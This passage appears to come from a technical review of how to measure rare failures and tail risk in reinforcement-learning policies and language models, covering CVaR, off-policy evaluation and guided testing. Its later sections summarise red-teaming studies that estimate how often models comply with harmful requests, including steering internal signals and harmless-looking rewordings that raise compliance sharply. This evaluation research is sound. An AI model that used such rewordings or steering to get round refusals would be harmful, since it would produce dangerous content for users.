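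Their test on market data suggests that caution can reduce returns. The agent had to limit the losses of someone who had sold a one-year stock-index option. On the Chinese CSI 300 index, the cautious version, which used an outer CVaR, lost 401, while the version with an outer mean lost 96. On the SSE 50 index, they lost 190 and 99. Both versions beat a standard hedging formula, which lost 455 and 253 on the two indexes. The test used only one price history per index, so it cannot show whether the cautious version would have done better in a bad year.

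### When CVaR helps for a different reason

*Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies rules that choose between two treatments based on a patient's characteristics. The method first estimates the distribution of outcomes for each patient under each treatment, then recommends the treatment that does better on a chosen criterion, such as the mean or CVaR.

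In one simulation, the training outcomes included occasional enormous gains that did not occur in the test data. Rules based on CVaR and other cautious criteria clearly outperformed the rule based on the mean. But the better treatment in this simulation shifts a patient's whole outcome distribution up by a fixed amount, so the same rule ideally maximizes both the mean and CVaR. CVaR did better because a few huge gains distort an estimate of the mean but barely affect the lower tail.

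Two further simulations, without a shift, support this explanation. When outcomes included rare, enormous gains, a random-forest version of the method chose the wrong treatment for 37% of patients when it used the mean and 12% when it used CVaR at α = 0.1. With bell-shaped noise, the error rates were 7.5% for the mean and 8.5% for CVaR. CVaR therefore helped by ignoring rare, misleading gains, and rare extreme losses in the training data could plausibly have the opposite effect.

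Fang and colleagues also used data from 1,046 participants in an HIV trial. The outcome was the change in the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. They trained and tested the rules on 200 random splits of the data. One rule used cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and exaggerate small probabilities.

| Criterion used to choose treatment | Mean change | CVaR at α = 0.25 |
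|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.0 | −108.8 |
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | 45.0 | −105.4 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 53.6 | −104.6 |

The CVaR rule lowered the mean by 9.0 points and raised the tail by 3.4. The prospect-theory rule did better on both measures, lowering the mean by only 0.4 and raising the tail by 4.2. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations between splits, which ranged from about 12 to 21. The CVaR rule is also based on the worst outcomes each patient might have, while the test averages the worst outcomes across all patients. A patient who is likely to do well under either treatment may therefore lose some average benefit to avoid an outcome that would never have been among the worst quarter of the group.

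## Can the tail be measured well enough to choose by it?

These rules treat a policy's spread or CVaR as known, but a tester estimates it from a limited number of rollouts, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any of them.

### What 1,000 rollouts can reveal

If a policy fails with probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 rollouts, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For n rollouts, the bound is roughly 3/n.

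A policy that fails once in 10,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-rollout test without failing, yet it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Testers need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. At the 80 seconds that Zeng and Dixit allowed for each trial on grass, that would take a robot four weeks of continuous walking. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, behaviour that nobody observed during development is likely to appear in use.

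Measuring a failure rate takes far more rollouts than seeing one failure. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√k after k failures, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the number of rollouts needed for a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000. One failure takes about 2,800 rollouts on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000.

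This arithmetic also assumes that the test rollouts are independent and resemble actual use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists several things an assessor must settle before claiming that a system is reliable, including usage patterns, version changes and dependence between interactions.

Variance is easier to calculate than a failure rate, but rare failures make it just as hard to estimate. For n rollouts, the standard error of the estimated variance, as a fraction of the true variance, is about

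√((κ − 1)/n)

Here κ is the kurtosis, E[(X − μ)⁴]/σ⁴. For normally distributed returns κ is 3, so 1,000 rollouts give an error of about 4.5%. Heavy tails raise κ, and with it the error, because a few extreme returns then supply most of the variance and the number of them in a sample varies by chance. The table shows the effect for a policy that returns 0 when it fails and 100 otherwise.

| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 rollouts | Relative error of variance | Failures in a million uses |
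|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | 8% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 31% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 316% | 100 |

When no failure appears, the estimated variance is zero, so the policy seems perfectly consistent.

CVaR at α = 0.01 uses only the worst ten of 1,000 returns. Suppose the same policy fails in 0.5% of rollouts, which makes its true CVaR 50. A sample typically contains between one and nine failures, and each lowers the estimate by 10, so the estimate can easily be anywhere from 10 to 90. Its standard error is about 22, while the standard error of the mean is about 0.2.

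### Choosing the cleanest record

The problem gets worse when a tester compares many policies. Suppose 20 policies each fail 1% of the time and the tester runs each one 100 times. Each policy has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so about seven will have a clean record. Picking one of those seven is no better than picking at random from all 20, and its observed failure rate of 0% understates the true rate of 1%.

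If one of the 20 policies were ten times safer, with a failure rate of 0.1%, it would probably have a clean record. But about seven worse policies would also have one, so a random choice among the clean policies would find the safer one only about one time in eight. Testing the clean policies again with fresh rollouts would help tell them apart. In 1,000 new rollouts each, the safer policy would fail about once and the others about ten times. The new rollouts also give an unbiased estimate of each policy's failure rate, as long as the tester doesn't mix in the old results.

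*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 versions of a controller for a simulated humanoid, saved at regular intervals during training. By the end of ordinary random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among them. Random testing had not identified the best versions even after 500,000 rollouts, more than the controller's training had used.

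Rare outcomes can also bias a comparison of means. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method unfair if it can choose the worse of two policies more often than the better one. They show that even running both policies and comparing their averages can be unfair when the better policy owes its advantage to rare large rewards. Rare failures can likewise make the worse policy look better. A policy that returns 100 but fails 1% of the time, returning 0, has a mean of 99, which is worse than a constant return of 99.5. But it has a 60% chance of never failing in 50 rollouts, in which case it looks better.

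### Estimating risk from old records

When testing a new policy is too dangerous or expensive, a company can use off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, weights each episode recorded under the existing policy. For each step, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the existing policy's probability, then multiplies these ratios together to get the episode's weight. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the existing one therefore count for more.

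Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, show that weighting the returns in this way corrects their mean but not their variance. Suppose every episode returns 100, the existing policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses one of them 90% of the time. The weights are 1.8 and 0.2, so the weighted returns are 180 and 20. Their mean is 100, which is correct, but their variance is 6,400 instead of zero.

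Chandak and colleagues estimate the variance with a different formula:

variance ≈ average of wG² − (average of wG in one half of the data) × (average of wG in the other half)

Here w is an episode's weight and G is its return. Splitting the data keeps any weight from being multiplied by itself, which would bias the result. They also give two kinds of confidence bounds. One kind is guaranteed to hold with the stated confidence but can be very wide. The other, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, is narrower but can fail more often than stated. Both patterns appeared in their tests on simulated diabetes treatment, a recommendation system and a small grid world.

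Long episodes are the main obstacle. If the existing policy gives every action a probability of at least 10%, a weight can grow tenfold at each step and reach 10 billion after ten steps. The problem also arises when the two policies are similar. If the existing policy chooses equally between two actions and the new one splits its choices 60 to 40, the average squared weight is 1.04 after one step but about 50 after 100 steps, so 1,000 records give roughly as much information as 20 rollouts of the new policy. For a walking robot that makes 1,000 decisions per rollout, no realistic number of records would be enough.

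Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, avoid this growth by studying problems with a single decision per episode, such as choosing a treatment for a patient. They estimate the whole distribution of rewards and then calculate any risk measure from it. If the estimated distribution is wrong by at most ε at every point, and rewards lie between 0 and D, the largest possible errors are:

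| Measure | Largest error | With D = 100 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Dε | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | Dε/α | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | Dε/α | 100 |
| Variance | 3D²ε | 300 |

At α = 0.01, the possible error covers the entire range of rewards. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are often much smaller. But ε shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so keeping the same error limit while lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data. The limits hold for all the measures at once, so a tester can compare several without weakening the guarantee.

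Importance sampling can also systematically favour the wrong policy. In one example, Doroudi and colleagues compare a policy that collects small immediate rewards with a much better one that follows a chain of states to a large reward. The recorded episodes come from the existing policy, which acts at random and rarely reaches the large reward. With 1,000 episodes, importance sampling rates the worse policy higher about 60% of the time. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights to reduce noise, does so about 95% of the time.

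In Doroudi and colleagues' other example, episodes last either 2 or 80 steps. One policy does well only in the short episodes and has a true mean of about 1.4, while the other does well in the long ones and has a mean of about 40. Importance sampling typically estimates these means as 0.98 and 0.01. The long episodes contribute almost nothing to the estimate because most of them have tiny weights. Doroudi and colleagues warn that this could favour an educational game that makes students leave early. For a robot whose episodes end when it falls, the same bias could favour the policy that makes it fall sooner.

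Distribution shift makes the estimates even less reliable. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small errors in an estimated return distribution can cause large errors in the estimated risk. For instance, if a policy's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, its mean return drops only from 99.9 to 99.5, but its CVaR at α = 0.01 drops from 90 to 50.

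Yoo and Woo train a policy on the worst risk within a set of plausible return distributions. The method takes the highest standard deviation and a cautious mean from the predictions of several critics, and it widens the set when those predictions differ more. In financial and self-driving tests, this reduced risk by 11.2% to 18.5% compared with the best earlier method. However, critics trained on the same records may make similar predictions about a situation missing from those records, and the method would then allow too little for error.

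If the critics disagree strongly enough, the worst CVaR in this set is the lower bound set by the mean and variance alone. So when the shape of the tail is too uncertain, a tail criterion in effect penalizes spread.

### Looking where failures are likely

A tester who can run the policy needs fewer rollouts if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose 1% of starting positions are risky, the policy fails from 1% of those, and it never fails from the rest. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the tester runs only risky starts, 1,000 rollouts contain about ten failures, and multiplying the observed rate by 0.01 gives an estimate of the overall rate.

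Uesato and colleagues used earlier, weaker versions of the agent being tested to find risky starts. The final humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 rollouts, far too rarely to train a network to predict which starts are dangerous. Earlier versions fell more often, and their results had already been recorded during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those results to predict the chance of failure from each start, then tested the final agent on the starts with the highest predicted risk. They did the same for a simulated racing car. The table gives median results for five agents in each task.

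| Task | Random tests per failure found | Guided tests per failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Random testing took 77 hours to find a failure of the humanoid, while guided testing took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. Guided testing needed 15,000 rollouts to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three at 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. The saving was smaller than for finding one failure because estimating a rate requires a sample of all kinds of failure, not just the easiest one to find. Among 50 controllers, guided testing picked one more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

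The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. If training removed the old faults and introduced a new one, the network would direct tests to the wrong starts. In the example above, if the policy also failed once in 5,000 rollouts from the supposedly safe starts, a tester who ran only risky starts would miss about two thirds of the failures. Uesato and colleagues reduce this danger by occasionally testing starts that look safe. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

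Researchers have adapted such methods to language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that models' failures follow systematic patterns, and its method learns to sample the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail. For models with error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%, its estimates had a relative standard error of about 1%. At a rate of 0.01%, random sampling would need about 100 million questions to be that precise. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead allocate more samples to partly written answers that seem likely to fail.

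Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the probability of an extreme answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. A tester can estimate each 10% from a modest sample. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate the probability of excessively long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. They caution that the result does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. It also depends on how the tester generates the prompts.

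This approach needs near misses that lead gradually to failure. It may therefore work better for a game score than for the walking robots Rahn and colleagues studied, which earned normal rewards until a sudden misstep.

### Extrapolating to failures that nobody has seen

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by making failures common and then calculating back to the original rate. In its main example, developers have fine-tuned a language model to write code that compares secret passwords securely. Two thousand rollouts typically contain no failure from either the original or fine-tuned model, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning helped. Measuring its effect directly takes several hundred thousand rollouts.

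Their method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities, and exaggerates the reversal until insecure code appears often. On this scale, the fine-tuned model has a strength of −1, the original 0 and the exaggerated versions more than 0. The method measures the failure rate P at one strength k and assumes that its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln P(target) = ln P(k) + slope × (target − k)

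At a strength of 4.5, 124 rollouts in a batch of 1,024 failed, or about 12%. If the slope were 1.6, the fine-tuned model's failure rate would be about 1.8 in 100,000. A 10% steeper slope would lower that estimate by a factor of 2.4, so the method needs an accurate slope. It calculates the slope from how the probability of each failed answer changes with strength.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. With about 1,000 labelled rollouts, the method estimated rates near 1 in 100,000. It requires access to both models' word probabilities and a failure that the tester can define in advance.

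In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a few test queries to a much larger number in deployment. A model that usually refuses a harmful request may still comply occasionally, so each query has its own probability p of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues score each test query as −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it. Under this rule, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

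Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.001. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied −ln p by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each of the next two tenfold increases does the same, −ln p falls to 3.9, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is a p of about 2%.

Jones and colleagues tested whether 100 to 1,000 queries could forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer requires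 many samples per query.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed to estimate such risks. They alter a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model and correct the result with importance weights. This method can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

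They also found that repeated sampling could change which model looked safer. With a single answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6%. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so this kind of extrapolation accounts for more uses but not for a change in conditions. Angell and colleagues show how much even a mild shift can matter. For one request, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings it was 28%. With ten thousand direct samples, a tester could easily detect the 28% risk but could not confirm the 1 in 8 million estimate.

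Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst case on queries left out of the test. However, they split 7,725 reworded queries at random, so most queries in one group probably had similar ones in the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which makes forecasts at that level hard to check even without distribution shift.

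### The cost of measuring post-update spread

The tails that Rahn and colleagues found after single updates are much easier to measure because they are not rare. If 10% of updates lead to a failure, a sample of 1,000 updates gives the left-tail probability (LTP) to within about 2 percentage points. A sample of that size cannot reliably distinguish an LTP of 1% from one of 0.5%, because it would contain only about ten failures or five, respectively.

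Each of these updates requires at least one rollout. At 1,000 time steps per rollout, the 10,000 updates that Jabs and colleagues tested for each robot would take 10 million steps, a sixth of the number used to train each policy. PPO requires more steps if the tester collects new data for every update, as Rahn and colleagues did.

Randomness in the environment further increases the number of rollouts needed. Suppose updates alone produce a standard deviation of 100 in return, and repeated rollouts of one policy have a standard deviation of 300. With one rollout per update, the measured standard deviation is √(100² + 300²), or about 316. Averaging 90 rollouts per update reduces it to about 105, but 1,000 updates then need 90,000 rollouts. Another method needs only two rollouts per update. It estimates the rollout variance from the difference between the two returns and subtracts it from the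 total variance. This gives the variance due to updates but not the shape of their tail.

Measuring the tail on a real robot would cause damage. With an LTP of 10%, testing 1,000 updates would produce about 100 failures, many of them falls. A tester would probably have to measure the spread in simulation and hope that it is similar on the real robot.

The kurtosis penalty that Jabs and colleagues tried avoids direct measurement of the spread during training, but only direct measurement showed that the penalty had increased the spread on halfcheetah. A developer who uses the penalty therefore still has to measure the spread directly at least once.
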